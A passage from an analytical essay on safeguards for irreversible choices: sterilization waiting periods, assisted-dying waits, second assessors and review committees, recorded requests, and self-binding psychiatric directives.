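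Patients are more divided. Of the 56 women interviewed by Hartheimer and colleagues, 13 liked the wait, 12 disliked it, 23 were neutral or had mixed feelings, and 8 first heard of it from the interviewer. A few thought the 30 days were a deadline, and three assumed that Medicaid or the hospital needed the time to prepare. Women who liked the wait had often changed their minds, but none who disliked it had. Many supporters were thinking of other women, since none reported that a clinician had forced her.

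Some of the critics had been unable to get sterilized when they wanted to. A 41-year-old with ten children said she first signed the consent form around the time she had her fifth son, and was told after each later pregnancy that she had to wait. The researchers note that racism, hospital logistics or a reluctant doctor may have contributed. Another woman signed two weeks before going into labor and learned of the 30-day wait only when it was too late to meet it.

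People who learn about the rule in detail tend to turn against it. In *Goals and Priorities of Community Members Regarding the Federally Mandated Medicaid Sterilization*, Arora, Larkin and colleagues (2025) describe ten groups of low-income Michigan residents, 85 people in all, who heard from experts, asked questions and debated the options. An earlier report on the same project, *In Informed Deliberations, Patients Call for Revision of the Federally-Mandated Medicaid Sterilization* (Goold, Larkin and colleagues, 2025), found that none of the groups would have kept the current policy. They wanted one rule for everybody, whatever their insurance, but could not agree on how long a wait should be, or whether to have one. Kavita Arora, who worked on both this project and the interviews, was not a neutral party, because she was also a member of the CECA workgroup, but this probably matters little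 given that every group rejected the current policy.

The test for whether a delay is worthwhile can be applied roughly to the 30-day wait. In Hahn's study, about 18% of requests failed because of the form. If a mistaken sterilization and a wrongly blocked one are equally bad, the wait is worthwhile only if more than 18% of women avoid a mistake by changing their minds during it, even ignoring the worry and the extra appointments. If a blocked sterilization is twice as bad as a mistaken one, as in Dworkin's ratio, the figure is 36%. If a mistaken sterilization is three times as bad as a blocked one, which is a reasonable view for a woman who could use an IUD in the meantime, it falls to 6%. Nobody has measured this share, but only 17% of the women in the pandemic study had changed their minds after eighteen months, and a single month would presumably change fewer. On these numbers, the 30-day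 wait is hard to justify unless one thinks a mistaken sterilization is much worse than a blocked one.

A 72-hour wait is easier to justify. It would still prevent women from signing the consent form in the delivery room and give them time to think. The woman who signed on May 25 and gave birth on June 17 could have the operation before going home.

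## Waiting periods in assisted dying

Countries and states that allow assisted dying require minimum waits ranging from nothing to about three months, because they weigh two errors very differently. The first is making a patient wait too long. A dying patient who has to wait 15 days for lethal drugs may be dead by then, or too confused to ask a second time, whereas a woman who misses the deadline for a publicly funded sterilization can try again a few weeks later. The second error is helping someone to die who would soon have wanted to live, which can't be undone.

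The table's entries for California and Canada come from the California Department of Public Health's *California End of Life Option Act 2025 Data Report* (2026) and *Practitioners' experiences with 2021 amendments to Canada's medical assistance in dying law* (Close, Downie and White, 2023). Those for Belgium, Austria and Australia come from *A Comprehensive Descriptive Matrix for the Restrictiveness of International Assisted Dying Programs* (2026), an appendix to a Harvard Law Review article.

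| Place | Minimum wait | Exemptions and shorter waits |
|---|---|---|
| Oregon | 15 days | No wait if doctors expect death within 15 days of the first request |
| California | 48 hours between two spoken requests | None |
| Canada, death reasonably foreseeable | None since 2021 | |
| Canada, death not reasonably foreseeable | 90 days from the start of the first assessment | Shorter if both assessments are complete and both clinicians agree that the patient will soon lose capacity |
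| Belgium | One month if death is clearly not near | No fixed wait if death is near |
| Austria | 12 weeks | Two weeks for terminal illness |
| Victoria | Nine days | Shorter if death is likely sooner |
| Australian Capital Territory | None | |

These waits start at different moments, so the numbers are only roughly comparable. Canada's wait starts at the first assessment, and California's at the first spoken request. Kaiser Permanente's *California End of Life Option Act* explains that a Californian's wait now begins when they ask any doctor, even one who refuses to take part. Patients also wait longer than the legal minimum, because two doctors still have to assess the request.

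### The move to shorter waits

In 2020, American states that allowed assisted dying required 0, 15 or 20 days between a patient's spoken requests, according to *Medical Aid in Dying* (Pope, 2020). Oregon began exempting patients close to death that year. Canada dropped its ten-day wait for patients whose deaths were foreseeable in 2021, California cut its wait from 15 days to 48 hours in 2022, and Washington State cut its wait from 15 days to seven in 2023. Compassion & Choices (2024), which campaigns for assisted dying, reports that nine of the 11 American jurisdictions that allow it have eased obstacles such as long waits and residency rules.

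Of the 1,739 Californians who began the process in 2025 and got a prescription that year, 82.5% made their second request within 14 days of the first, which the old law would not have allowed.

Oregon keeps the waiting period for most people but exempts those it would harm most. In 2025, 193 of the 637 people who received prescriptions (30%) were exempt, according to the Oregon Health Authority. Canada had a similar exemption before it dropped its ten-day wait, and doctors used it about as often. *Experiences of healthcare providers with eligible patients' loss of decision-making capacity* (Variath, Peter and colleagues, 2022) cites official figures showing that 34.3% of people who had an assisted death in 2020 had a shortened wait.

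An exemption only works if doctors can predict who needs it. Many Canadian practitioners found it hard to tell when a patient was about to lose capacity, which can happen overnight. Oregon's exemption doesn't cover loss of capacity, because it applies only to patients who are about to die. Victoria's doesn't cover it either, but Queensland and Western Australia also exempt people who are likely to lose capacity. According to the Harvard appendix, patients deciding whether to start the process cannot know if they will qualify for an exemption. The waiting period may therefore deter a frightened patient who would have been exempt.

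Lawmakers in England and Wales considered a longer wait. Under the Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill, two doctors would have assessed the patient at least seven days apart, and a panel would then have reviewed the case. A 14-day reflection period, which could be shortened, would have followed (Nugent, 2026, *UK End of Life Bill*). Most patients would have waited at least three weeks, plus the panel's review time.

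The bill passed the House of Commons in 2025 but ran out of time in the House of Lords in April 2026, after a group of peers tabled hundreds of amendments (Macdonald, 2026, *Why assisted dying bill is returning to Parliament*). Labour MP Lauren Edwards reintroduced it in June, but the Commons rejected it on 11 September by 286 votes to 270 (Pylas, 2026, *UK lawmakers vote down bill to allow assisted dying in England*). Assisted dying remains illegal in England and Wales, though Mullock (2026), in *Assisted dying’s journey through Parliament comes to a halt*, thinks the debate is far from over. The bill's opponents worried mainly about coercion, disabled people and mental illness, so a longer waiting period would probably have reassured few of them.

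### How many people die waiting

The most striking argument for California's change is that many patients died during the old waiting period. Dr Spielvogel, a Californian doctor, told a UK parliamentary committee in January 2025 that about 30% had done so, according to Hansard's *Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2025).

Spielvogel didn't name a study, but the figure probably comes from research by Huong Nguyen and colleagues at Kaiser Permanente Southern California, a large health system. They followed 379 patients who asked about assisted dying in the first year of the state's law. CancerNetwork's *Terminal Cancer Patients in California Made Majority of Aid-In-Dying Drug Requests* reports that 21% died or became too ill to proceed, 16% were ineligible, and 46% were eligible and made a first spoken request to a doctor.

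The 15-day wait started with that first spoken request, and the 21% appear to have dropped out before the wait began. Yet Compassion & Choices' *Participation in California End of Life Option Act Dips Slightly* cites the study as showing that a third of patients die before completing the process, including 21% during the 15-day wait. By the time the group's political arm was sponsoring the 2021 bill, it was arguing that a third of eligible patients didn't make it through the waiting period, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 380* (2021). Spielvogel's 30% is close to this last version.

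The share who died during the wait itself is less certain. Lynch (2018), in *Kaiser Permanente Southern California Study Shows California End of Life Option Act*, reports that 176 patients made a first request and 92 received a prescription. The other 84, or 48% of those who started the wait, did not receive one. Some of them died during the wait, but others may have been ineligible, changed their minds or still been going through the process when the study ended.

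So 30% is a reasonable guess rather than a finding. Oregon's exemptions make it more believable, because doctors there expected a similar share of recipients to die within 15 days of their first request.

Far fewer Californians seem to drop out now. Of the 1,798 people who began the process in 2025, 59 (3%) had no prescription by the end of the year, and some of those had presumably just started. The comparison with the Kaiser study is loose, however, because doctors may not send the state any forms for a patient who dies before getting a prescription.

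### Losing capacity during the wait

Some patients live through the wait but can no longer consent at the end of it. Variath and colleagues interviewed 30 Canadian doctors, nurses and social workers between November 2020 and March 2021, when the ten-day wait still applied. All had known eligible patients who lost capacity before an assisted death. Canadian law then required every patient to consent again just before receiving the drugs, so these patients could not go ahead. (Canada now lets some patients waive this final consent in advance.)

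One clinician described patients who asked for an assisted death only when they were "beyond the end of their rope". The clinician then had to persuade them to wait about twelve days. Another remembered a man who had struggled to accept the patient's decision. When he learned that the assisted death could not happen, after everything had been ready, he screamed and threw things down a hallway. A nurse described a patient who lived for another week after losing capacity, in a facility with little experience of palliative care.

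The wait also harmed people who kept their capacity. Some refused pain relief or took too little because they feared it would cloud their minds and disqualify them. One coordinator knew of nursing teams that had stopped patients' long-acting painkillers for the same reason. Participants thought this was usually a mistake, since severe pain can also make it hard to think clearly.

Most participants who continued to care for these patients, however, thought they had managed the pain and other symptoms well, and some relatives who opposed assisted dying were relieved.

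The interviews can't show how often patients lose capacity during a wait, because the researchers looked for people who had seen it happen. The ten-day rule also wasn't always the cause. Many patients asked late because nobody had told them how ill they were or that assisted dying was available. Others lived far from a willing doctor, including a man in the north whom the team could reach only by plane. Dropping the wait helps such patients only if the rest of the process is fast.

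### People who receive the drugs and don't take them

A waiting period would be easier to justify if many people changed their minds. In Oregon and California, about a third of the people who get the drugs never take them, which might suggest that many do. In Oregon, 5,520 people have received prescriptions since 1997, and 3,691 (67%) have died from taking the drugs. In California, 6,758 of the 10,213 people who have received prescriptions since 2016 (66.2%) have died this way.

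But not taking the drugs is weak evidence of a changed mind, partly because the state's information is incomplete. Of the 637 Oregonians who received prescriptions in 2025, 358 had taken the drugs by late January 2026, and 100 had died of other causes without taking them. The state did not yet know whether the remaining 179 had taken the drugs or, in many cases, whether they were still alive.

Some people wait longer. Of the 400 Oregonians who died from taking the drugs in 2025, 42 had received their prescriptions in earlier years. One person had first asked for the drugs almost seven years before dying.

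Others want the drugs in case they need them later. Susan Talamantes Eggman, the state senator who wrote the bill that shortened California's wait, told Public News Service (2021) that people who don't use the prescription often get "peace of mind" from having it. Nugent, who has campaigned for assisted dying for fifteen years, writes that when his wife, Anne, had terminal cancer, she prepared to end her own life in case it became necessary. He says that having a plan made her life much better, and that she died of natural causes.

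The state figures also cannot show what happens during the wait, because they count people who have a prescription and so have already finished waiting. Spielvogel told the committee that he and his colleagues hardly ever saw anyone change their mind between the first request and the second, and that patients had usually been thinking about it for weeks before they first asked. This is a doctor's recollection, not a count, and he plainly favors the shorter wait. In the Kaiser figures, 17% of the patients who inquired made no first request, although they were eligible and had not died or become too ill. Some of them may have decided against it, while others may still have been thinking.

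### How many would have to change their minds

Under the earlier test, rL > bD + c, a delay is worthwhile only if enough patients change their minds (r). Suppose that 30% of patients die during a 15-day wait and that all of them would have taken the drugs, so the wait defeats the wishes of 30% (b). Suppose also that a mistaken death and a wrongly blocked one are equally bad (L = D), and that the wait imposes no other burden (c = 0). The wait is then worthwhile only if more than 30% of patients change their minds.

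Many of them might not have taken the drugs. If only 67% would have, as in Oregon since 1997, b falls to 0.30 × 0.67, and the wait is worthwhile if about 20% change their minds. This calculation combines a death rate from California with a rate of use from Oregon, where patients and doctors may behave differently, but California's own rate of use, 66.2%, gives the same result to the nearest percentage point. The 30% death rate is less certain than the rate of use.

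The 20% threshold is also too favorable to the wait. It is based on the assumption that some of the people who died waiting would have left the drugs unused, but that everyone who changed their mind would otherwise have taken them. A person who has doubts after a week can decide not to take the drugs, in which case the wait did not protect them from anything. If a third of the people who changed their minds would have done this, the benefit shrinks by a third and the threshold rises back to 30%. Patients who would never have taken the drugs also lose the peace of mind that Eggman describes if they die without them.

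But many people would reject the assumption that the two errors are equally bad. Someone who takes the drugs by mistake may lose months of life, or much more if the prognosis was wrong, while someone who dies waiting loses control over their last days and may suffer badly. If the first loss is ten times as bad as the second, the 20% threshold falls to 2%. With Dworkin's ratio, in which wrongly blocking a wish is twice as bad as granting a mistaken one, the threshold rises from 20% to 40%.

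If Spielvogel is right that almost nobody changes their mind, 15 days for everyone is hard to defend even at the 2% threshold. Oregon's current rule is easier to defend. If doctors correctly exempted everyone who would otherwise die waiting, b would be close to zero, and the wait would only need to help enough people to outweigh two more weeks of suffering and worry for the others.

### Reasons to keep a wait

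In Fierce Healthcare's *Mostly cancer patients who opt for physician-assisted deaths in Oregon and Washington*, Daniel Sulmasy, a doctor and ethicist at Georgetown University, worries that people now see the safeguards in the original laws as barriers and are removing them. He cites Oregon's exemption, which lets some patients take the drugs within two days. His warning about how these laws change is fair, since some voters and legislators may have accepted assisted dying only because of its safeguards, but it doesn't show that any particular waiting period protects patients.

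The Disability Rights Education and Defense Fund, an American advocacy group, opposed California's cut in the waiting period to 48 hours on the grounds that "a bad day should not be a death sentence a few hours later". The minimum is 48 hours, not a few, but a bad spell can easily last longer. The group also pointed out that many disabled people have outlived a mistaken terminal diagnosis. In Oregon, where the law requires a prognosis of six months or less, 6% of those who died from taking the drugs in 2025 had lived more than six months after getting their prescriptions. Zubir Ahmed, a surgeon and MP, told the House of Commons that he is "as often wrong as I am right" when he predicts whether a patient has six months to live. A 15-day wait would expose very few such errors, because they take months to come to light.

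Time also helps doctors assess the patient. Dr Kaan, who practices in Oregon and Washington, told the parliamentary committee that doctors look for a decision that stays the same over time. This matters especially if the patient may be depressed, since a low mood can lift. Checking that a decision is stable requires more than one conversation, but not necessarily 15 days between them.

Kaan also said that relatives who put pressure on patients are almost always trying to talk them out of an assisted death. If so, a longer wait mostly gives relatives more time to do that. Kaan had never come across a patient whose family was pushing them toward an assisted death, but such pressure is easy to hide from a doctor.

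Close and colleagues interviewed 32 Canadian doctors and nurse practitioners who assess patients for assisted death or provide it, and nearly all were glad that the ten-day wait was gone. Patients had often been angry to learn of the wait, because they had already been thinking about an assisted death for some time. One practitioner estimated that clinicians had been waiving the wait in close to half of cases.

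Only one of the 32 preferred the old rule. This practitioner thought people should pause and make sure, and valued the time the wait gave families to come together. Without the wait, clinicians also felt more pressure to act quickly. The researchers recruited partly through the professional association for this work, so they probably heard from few skeptics. The delay test doesn't account for the benefit to families, who can gain from ten days together even if the patient never wavers. But a doctor can suggest waiting ten days without the law requiring it of a patient who has only five days to live.

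### When death is not near

The case for a long wait is much stronger when the patient might otherwise live for years, because a mistaken death then takes away far more life and few patients will die before the wait is over. Canada, Belgium and Austria all require longer waits in such cases.

Canada's 90 days also give clinicians time to do what the law requires. They must tell the patient about ways to relieve the suffering, such as counseling, disability support and palliative care where appropriate, and offer consultations with people who provide them. Both clinicians must then agree that the patient has seriously considered these options. If neither is an expert in the patient's condition, they must consult someone who is. Few people have gone through this process so far. In 2021, the year it began, it accounted for 219 deaths, or 2% of assisted deaths in Canada.

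Such a wait does harm mainly by prolonging the suffering of everyone who has to go through it, since these patients qualify only if their suffering is intolerable to them. Suppose that a mistaken assisted death is 20 times as bad as wrongly denying someone an assisted death, that 2% of patients die or lose capacity during the 90 days, and that three more months of suffering are half as bad as being denied an assisted death. The wait is then worthwhile if more than (0.02 + 0.5) ÷ 20, or 2.6%, of patients change their minds. These numbers are invented, but the example illustrates how a long wait can be worthwhile even if few people change their minds.

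Whether people change their minds may depend on what happens during the 90 days. One practitioner told Close and colleagues that some patients can't get cognitive behavioral therapy, a common psychological treatment, even when it is recommended. Three months is long enough to try a new painkiller or arrange help at home, but a patient who spends that time waiting for therapy may still have the same reasons to die.

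## Second doctors, witnesses and review panels

A 15-day wait does not remove the pressure on a patient whose son keeps mentioning what her nursing home costs. An independent check adds someone who has nothing to gain from either decision and can talk to her without her son in the room.

Doctors can influence patients too, without meaning to. RTE's *Jaarverslag 2025*, the annual report of the five Dutch euthanasia review committees, describes a woman in her eighties with Alzheimer's disease who asked to die. Dutch law requires the doctor to consult an independent doctor, who must see the patient and give a written opinion. Her own doctor thought a stranger might intimidate her, so he introduced the second doctor himself, then stayed for the consultation out of professional interest. He said nothing, but several times she looked at him questioningly when the second doctor asked her something.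 The committee ruled that the consultation had not been independent, because it could not exclude that he had influenced her and because his presence alone made it harder for her to speak freely or change her mind.

A second case in the same report concerned a woman in her fifties with post-traumatic stress disorder and autism. She refused to see any new psychiatrist, and the psychiatrist who already knew her was a friend and close colleague of the doctor who would end her life. To keep their judgments separate, the doctor had someone else request his opinion and never discussed the patient with him. The committee accepted that the psychiatrist had formed his own view, but still found against the doctor because she had not tested her conclusions against his. A second assessor is supposed to judge the case separately and then debate it with the first, and friends may find it hard to do both.

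### Second assessors

In Canada, two clinicians must find a patient eligible for an assisted death. Health Canada's *Sixth Annual Report on Medical Assistance in Dying in Canada* (2025) records that clinicians found 1,327 of 22,535 requests (5.9%) ineligible in 2024. They refused 26% of requests from patients whose deaths were not foreseeable (321 of 1,233), but only 2.9% from patients whose deaths were foreseeable (587 of 20,399). They refused the other 419 before deciding which group the patient belonged to. The figures cover refusals by either clinician, so second assessors probably made only some of them.

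The most common reason for a refusal was that the patient lacked capacity (425 cases). Clinicians found that a request was not voluntary in 45 cases, or one request in 500. The true number may be higher, since a clinician who has found one reason to refuse can stop looking for others, and a patient who hides pressure from others isn't counted. Another 55 people withdrew their requests at least partly because relatives or others who mattered to them did not support assisted dying. That fits Dr Kaan's impression that families mostly push against it, although relatives can disapprove without pressuring the patient.

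Counting refusals also misses some of what assessors do, because an assessor who tells a patient about a better painkiller may change the outcome without refusing the request. Of the 692 Canadians who withdrew, 315 had accepted some other way to relieve their suffering, and 196 had decided against an assisted death after learning more about it (some gave both reasons).

Independence may be harder to achieve where few clinicians provide assisted dying. In Canada, 102 practitioners provided 38% of the assisted deaths for people whose natural death was foreseeable. Clinicians in such a small field are likely to know each other, as the two Dutch psychiatrists did.

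### Witnesses and organ donor advocates

A witness confirms that the right person signed a request and appeared to do so willingly. In Oregon, a written request for lethal drugs needs two witnesses, at least one of whom must be neither a relative nor an heir. This protects reasonably well against forgery, but a witness may spend only a few minutes with the patient and usually has no training in recognizing pressure.

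Some patients also struggle to find a witness. Dying with Dignity NSW's *NSW VAD Board* (2025) reports that the group's volunteer witnesses have helped well over 200 applicants in New South Wales. The volunteers don't stand to inherit anything, but they aren't neutral, because the group supports assisted dying.

Since 2007, federal rules in the United States have required transplant hospitals to give each living organ donor an independent advocate who does not routinely work on transplants. A woman who gives her brother a kidney undergoes an irreversible operation that does nothing for her own health, and the doctors trying to save him have a reason to want her to agree. The advocate advises her, protects her interests, and makes sure that her decision is informed and free from coercion. She must also be able to withdraw confidentially, so her family need not find out that she changed her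 mind.

An assessor judges whether a person meets the criteria, whereas an advocate takes the person's side. This works well when a sister wants to refuse to donate an organ but is afraid to. It is harder when she insists on donating and the advocate thinks the operation is bad for her, because the advocate must both protect her interests and respect her decision. The hospital that performs the transplant also often employs the advocate, which makes the advocate less independent.

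### Approval beforehand and review afterwards

In Victoria, two doctors assess the patient, who must make three separate requests for assisted dying. One of the doctors then applies for a permit from the state health department. The Voluntary Assisted Dying Review Board (2025) reviews every case once it is over. In the year to June 2025, 837 people applied and the department issued 634 permits, but 171 applicants died before they got one. Most of those 171 had completed one or both medical assessments but gone no further, so the permit itself was probably not the main delay. The board thinks many people apply very late in their illness and underestimate how long the process takes.

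Dutch committees review cases only after the patient has died. The doctor reports the death to the municipal coroner, who passes the file to a committee of a lawyer, a doctor and an ethicist. Legally trained secretaries sort the files first, and in 2025 they marked 95% as raising no questions. Committee members assessed those online and moved 65 of them to a meeting for fuller discussion. In 23 cases, the committees called in the doctor to explain, and in seven of these they found that the doctor had not met every legal requirement. There were six such findings in 2024, according to the health minister's letter to parliament (Hermans, *Brief van de Minister van Volksgezondheid, Welzijn en Sport*, 2026).

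The committees judged about 11,250 cases in 2025, including a backlog, and found fault in seven, or roughly one in 1,600. Two of these are described above. In the other five, the fault was in how the doctor carried out the procedure, for instance in not checking properly that the patient was deeply unconscious. No committee concluded that anyone had pressured a patient into asking to die.

The wording of the law partly explains this. A committee decides for itself whether the doctor consulted an independent colleague. But the law requires only that the doctor became convinced the request was voluntary, so the committee examines how the doctor investigated and whether the conviction was reasonable. According to BioEdge, a bioethics news site, a study of earlier adverse findings showed the same pattern. Even on questions such as suffering, the committees generally considered whether the doctor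 had been thorough rather than whether the doctor was right.

Review after a death can change how doctors handle later cases, though it comes too late to help the patient who died. In 2025 the committees noticed that second doctors regularly failed to see patients alone. They raised this with the organization that trains those doctors and spoke about it at training sessions. Approval beforehand can prevent a mistake, but it delays every applicant, including those with very little time left to live.

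### What a low refusal rate means

A good check and a nearly useless one can produce the same number of refusals. Suppose that second assessors refuse 10 of every 1,000 patients they see, all of them correctly. If the first doctors let through only 12 people whom they should have refused, the second assessors have caught 10 and missed 2. If the first doctors let through 100, the second assessors have missed 90. (These numbers are invented.)

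Much of the screening probably happens early. RTE has no count of the requests that Dutch doctors refuse, but suggests that refusals may be more common than euthanasia. Health Canada likewise thinks that many clinicians don't report a request from someone who plainly fails to qualify. Doctors are also likely to take more care when they know that a committee will read the file, so an effective committee might find little to criticize.

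The evidence on capacity is less reassuring, since doctors in the hospital studies described earlier missed 58% of the patients who lacked it. If a second doctor's mistakes were independent of the first's, the two together would miss 34% (0.58 × 0.58). If both overlooked the same patients, perhaps because those patients are pleasant and talk fluently, they would still miss 58%. Doctors who assess a request to die presumably look harder than doctors on an ordinary ward, but a second doctor who has much the same conversation with the patient will probably still repeat some of the first's mistakes. This is a reason for the second assessor to use a structured interview.

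To find out how many mistakes get through, researchers would have to reassess a random sample of patients whom two doctors had already approved. Ganzini's Oregon survey of depression came fairly close to doing this. Such a study would burden dying people, but without one, neither supporters nor critics can conclude much from a low refusal rate.

A higher refusal rate would not necessarily mean that a check worked better, because some of the extra refusals would be wrong. A refusal also does not always prevent a death. The Voluntary Assisted Dying Review Board mentions a coroner's finding about several people who took their own lives after doctors found them ineligible, or because they believed doctors would.

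### New York's recorded request

New York's 2026 law requires a patient to request medical aid in dying both in writing and orally, with the oral request recorded on audio or video. The Petrie-Flom Center's *New York Enacts Medical Aid in Dying*, by Etkin, Robertson and King, calls the recording requirement the law's most novel provision and says it is meant to provide a verifiable record that the request was voluntary.

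A recording would give a later reviewer evidence besides the doctor's account. In the Dutch nursing home, a video could have shown the woman turning to her doctor, although a sound recording would not have captured it. But no recording shows what happened before it began, and a patient under pressure from her son can repeat a rehearsed statement even when he is out of the room.

Etkin and colleagues doubt that anyone can reliably tell a real recording from a deepfake, a convincing imitation made with AI. A fake recording alone should not be enough to obtain the drugs, because a forger would still have to deceive or recruit the doctors who meet the patient. Deepfakes are more likely to weaken real recordings as evidence, since a relative who wants to contest a genuine request can now claim that the video is fake.

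The rule could also exclude people who can't speak. Up to 95% of people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually paralyzes the body, eventually can't meet their communication needs with natural speech. Accepting a speech device or an eye-tracking system would solve this problem for many, but some would then face another obstacle, because New York also requires patients to take the drugs themselves. Other patients may find being recorded undignified. Etkin and colleagues found no pilot studies of how patients experience such a recording, which is a serious gap for a rule that every applicant must follow.

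### Pressure that no person applies

Assessors and witnesses look for someone applying pressure, but sometimes the pressure comes from a person's circumstances instead. For example, a woman with severe lung disease might live in a damp third-floor flat and be unable to get help at home. She hates depending on her daughter, who begs her not to ask for an assisted death. Two assessors could correctly find that she has capacity, understands her options and is under no pressure from anyone. But she might want to live if she had a dry ground-floor flat and a daily carer.

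*Barriers and Safeguards*, a Note in the Harvard Law Review in June 2026, calls this kind of objection the background inequality critique. The critique is that poor people may choose an assisted death because they feel like a burden or can't get supportive care, so the choice may not be authentically their own. On this view, no set of safeguards can solve the problem while the inequality remains, because the pressure comes from the person's circumstances. The Danish Council of Ethics reached a similar conclusion in 2023, stating that only a complete ban would protect the most vulnerable.

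The Note also presents two replies. Udo Schüklenk argues that the critique would make people who are able to decide wait for a perfect system that will almost certainly never exist. Alexandra Mullock and Jonathan Lewis point out that a ban creates its own inequality, because only people with money can travel to a country where assisted dying is legal.

The Note found no sign that poor people are overrepresented among those who have an assisted death. One might expect such overrepresentation if poverty drove many people to assisted death. No government directly collects recipients' incomes, so researchers estimate them from home addresses. None of five such comparisons, four from Canada and one from Switzerland, found that people with low estimated incomes were disproportionately likely to have an assisted death.

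The Note then compares the education of American recipients with that of all adults in the same state. It counts anyone whose education is unknown as having a high school education or less. The table shows its figures for 2024.

| State | High school or less: all adults | High school or less: recipients | Bachelor's degree or higher: all adults | Bachelor's degree or higher: recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
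| California | 36.8% | 24.8% | 34.6% | 49.8% |
| Colorado | 28.4% | 27.0% | 42.8% | 51.0% |
| New Jersey | 35.4% | 33.6% | 41.3% | 52.5% |
| Oregon | 32.2% | 32.4% | 35.0% | 44.7% |

Graduates are clearly overrepresented in all four states. The Note also concludes that people with little education are less likely than others to have an assisted death. That was true in most of the states and years it covers from 2021 to 2024, but in 2024 the difference was statistically significant only in California. Hawaii looked like an exception in 2023 because the state had no education data for 23 of the 26 recipients counted in the lowest group. Excluding those 23 lowers the group's share of recipients from 51% to about 11%.

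Education is only a rough guide to wealth, as the Note acknowledges, because illness can impoverish highly educated people. A better comparison would be with people who were dying, but the states don't publish education figures for them. Poorer people are more likely to develop serious illnesses, so an even smaller share of the poorer people who qualify may be using the laws.

The larger problem is that poverty can make an assisted death both more attractive and harder to get. Suppose poor patients are one and a half times as likely as others to want one, but only half as likely to find a willing doctor and complete the paperwork. Their rate of assisted death would then be three-quarters of everyone else's (1.5 × 0.5), even though poverty had increased their demand for it. The Note is right that the figures undermine the claim that poor people are dying this way in disproportionate numbers,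 but the figures can't rule out that poverty influenced the decisions of those who did.

Health Canada has slightly more direct evidence. Among people who had an assisted death in 2024, 2.5% needed palliative care but did not receive it, and 0.1% needed disability support but did not receive it. Most of those people confirmed that the services were accessible to them. But these figures depend on what clinicians knew and reported, and patients may not mention a need that nobody has offered to meet.

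The critique is weakest as an argument for refusing someone who has a few weeks to live and would die of their illness whatever their housing. It is much stronger for the woman with lung disease if she could live for years, because refusing her at least leaves time for help to arrive. But a refusal does not provide that help, and an assessor who learns that she would want to live if she had a carer usually has no power to arrange one.

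## Ulysses contracts in psychiatry

P, the former electrician with bipolar disorder, would need a self-binding directive, often called a Ulysses contract, to ask in writing for compulsory admission at the start of his next manic episode. Neither a second doctor nor a waiting period would get him into hospital at that point.

A self-binding directive is a kind of psychiatric advance directive, a document in which people state, while well, what treatment they want in a later mental health crisis. In an ordinary directive, a person might name a drug that has worked before, refuse one with bad side effects and give the number of a friend to call. According to *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, a German study, a person making a self-binding directive also agrees in advance to compulsory admission or treatment, and cannot revoke the agreement once the crisis it covers has begun.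 A member of the treatment team signs it too, which an ordinary directive doesn't require.

Ordinary and self-binding directives often have opposite aims. People usually write ordinary directives to avoid compulsory treatment or make it more bearable, whereas someone writing a self-binding directive wants compulsory treatment sooner. Good results for ordinary directives are therefore weak evidence about self-binding ones.

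### One directive from start to finish

In *Ulysses looks back*, Stephenson, Scholten and colleagues (2026) present what they believe is the first case report of someone using a self-binding directive. "Jessica" (a pseudonym) is a widowed mother of two in her fifties who has had bipolar disorder for decades. She had just been offered a new job and was afraid of losing it to another manic episode. She knew that she might refuse to go to hospital when manic, and that she stops taking olanzapine, which doctors often prescribe for her mania, because it makes her gain weight.

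Jessica wrote a first draft online with an independent facilitator, then met her psychiatrist, the facilitator and a relative to complete it. At that meeting she still had the capacity to decide about her treatment, but her mood was low and she found it hard to imagine recovering, so they postponed finishing the draft until she was better. The psychiatrist then recorded an assessment of her capacity, and Jessica added a note that she was thinking more clearly.

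She listed the signs of an approaching manic episode: spending a lot of money, not sleeping, having too much energy and inviting "random people" into her life. She wrote that she needed to be in hospital if she became "psychotically manic". She would accept a sedative and a higher dose of her usual antipsychotic. She advised against olanzapine and refused electroconvulsive therapy (ECT). She described how professionals could tell she had lost capacity. When the researchers asked what professionals should do if she later contradicted the plan, she said they should follow it, "because that's me being my best friend".

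The document was added to her medical records in August 2021, with an alert for staff to read it. When she began to relapse the following year, she agreed with what she had written and was willing to plan her care. As the mania got worse, she rejected the document and said she had written it while depressed. This was plausible because her low mood had interrupted the drafting. But the clinicians could read her note about recovering, the psychiatrist's assessment and her description of herself when manic. They detained her under the Mental Health Act.

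Almost a year later, when she had recovered, Jessica told the researchers that the clinicians had been right to follow the plan. She kept the self-binding part but changed some of the rest. The assessment had frightened her, partly because so many people came into her home, so she asked that the police attend in future only if necessary.

Gergel and Owen propose a similar directive for patients like P, which would also let the person say how long treatment is likely to take and what behavior should bring it to an end. A court or tribunal would consider these wishes but would not have to follow them. Under the release rule, the person could revoke or change the directive whenever they had capacity, so it would bind P only while he was too ill to decide.

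Jessica's case shows that the procedure can work and that a patient can approve of it before and after a detention, but not how often patients approve. The researchers chose her partly because she was keen to publish her story, and a patient who left hospital furious would have been less likely to volunteer.

### Where "binding" means a request

In England and Wales, a self-binding directive is a request that professionals should take into account when they apply the ordinary law on detention, so Jessica's directive did not oblige anyone to admit her. Two doctors and an approved mental health professional, often a social worker, must still agree that detaining the person is necessary and lawful.

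The Mental Health Act 2025, which the government is bringing into force in stages, gives a statutory basis to advance choice documents, in which people record their wishes about care in case they become ill. Clinicians will have to consider those wishes, but the Act does not require them to grant a request for early admission. Refusals can have more legal force than requests. Jessica wrote her document mainly to request admission, but that request probably had less legal force than her refusal of ECT, which she had never had and was not expecting.

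The Netherlands and Washington State go further. *An International Comparison of Psychiatric Advance Directive Policy* (Gloeckler, Scholten and colleagues) compares the law in eleven jurisdictions and is the source for most of the table. Its account of England and Wales predates the 2025 Act.

| | Netherlands | Washington State | England and Wales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity at signing | An independent expert certifies it | The law presumes it in adults | The law presumes it |
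| What sets the directive in motion | Signs the person has listed | Criteria the person has set | Loss of capacity, with separate legal criteria for detention |
| Who decides on admission over a refusal | A judge | A clinician at the hospital | Two doctors and an approved mental health professional |
| Length of stay | The person states it in the directive | Up to 14 days | The ordinary law on detention applies |
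| Revocation | In writing | The person may give up the right to revoke while lacking capacity | No formal steps |
| Effect of asking for admission | Binding once a judge authorizes it | Can override a later refusal | Professionals must weigh it |

The Dutch parliament first allowed self-binding in an act published in the official gazette, Staatsblad (2006). The act let hospitals admit and treat unwilling patients who had agreed to this earlier, while competent. It took effect in 2008, and a broader law on compulsory care replaced it in 2020.

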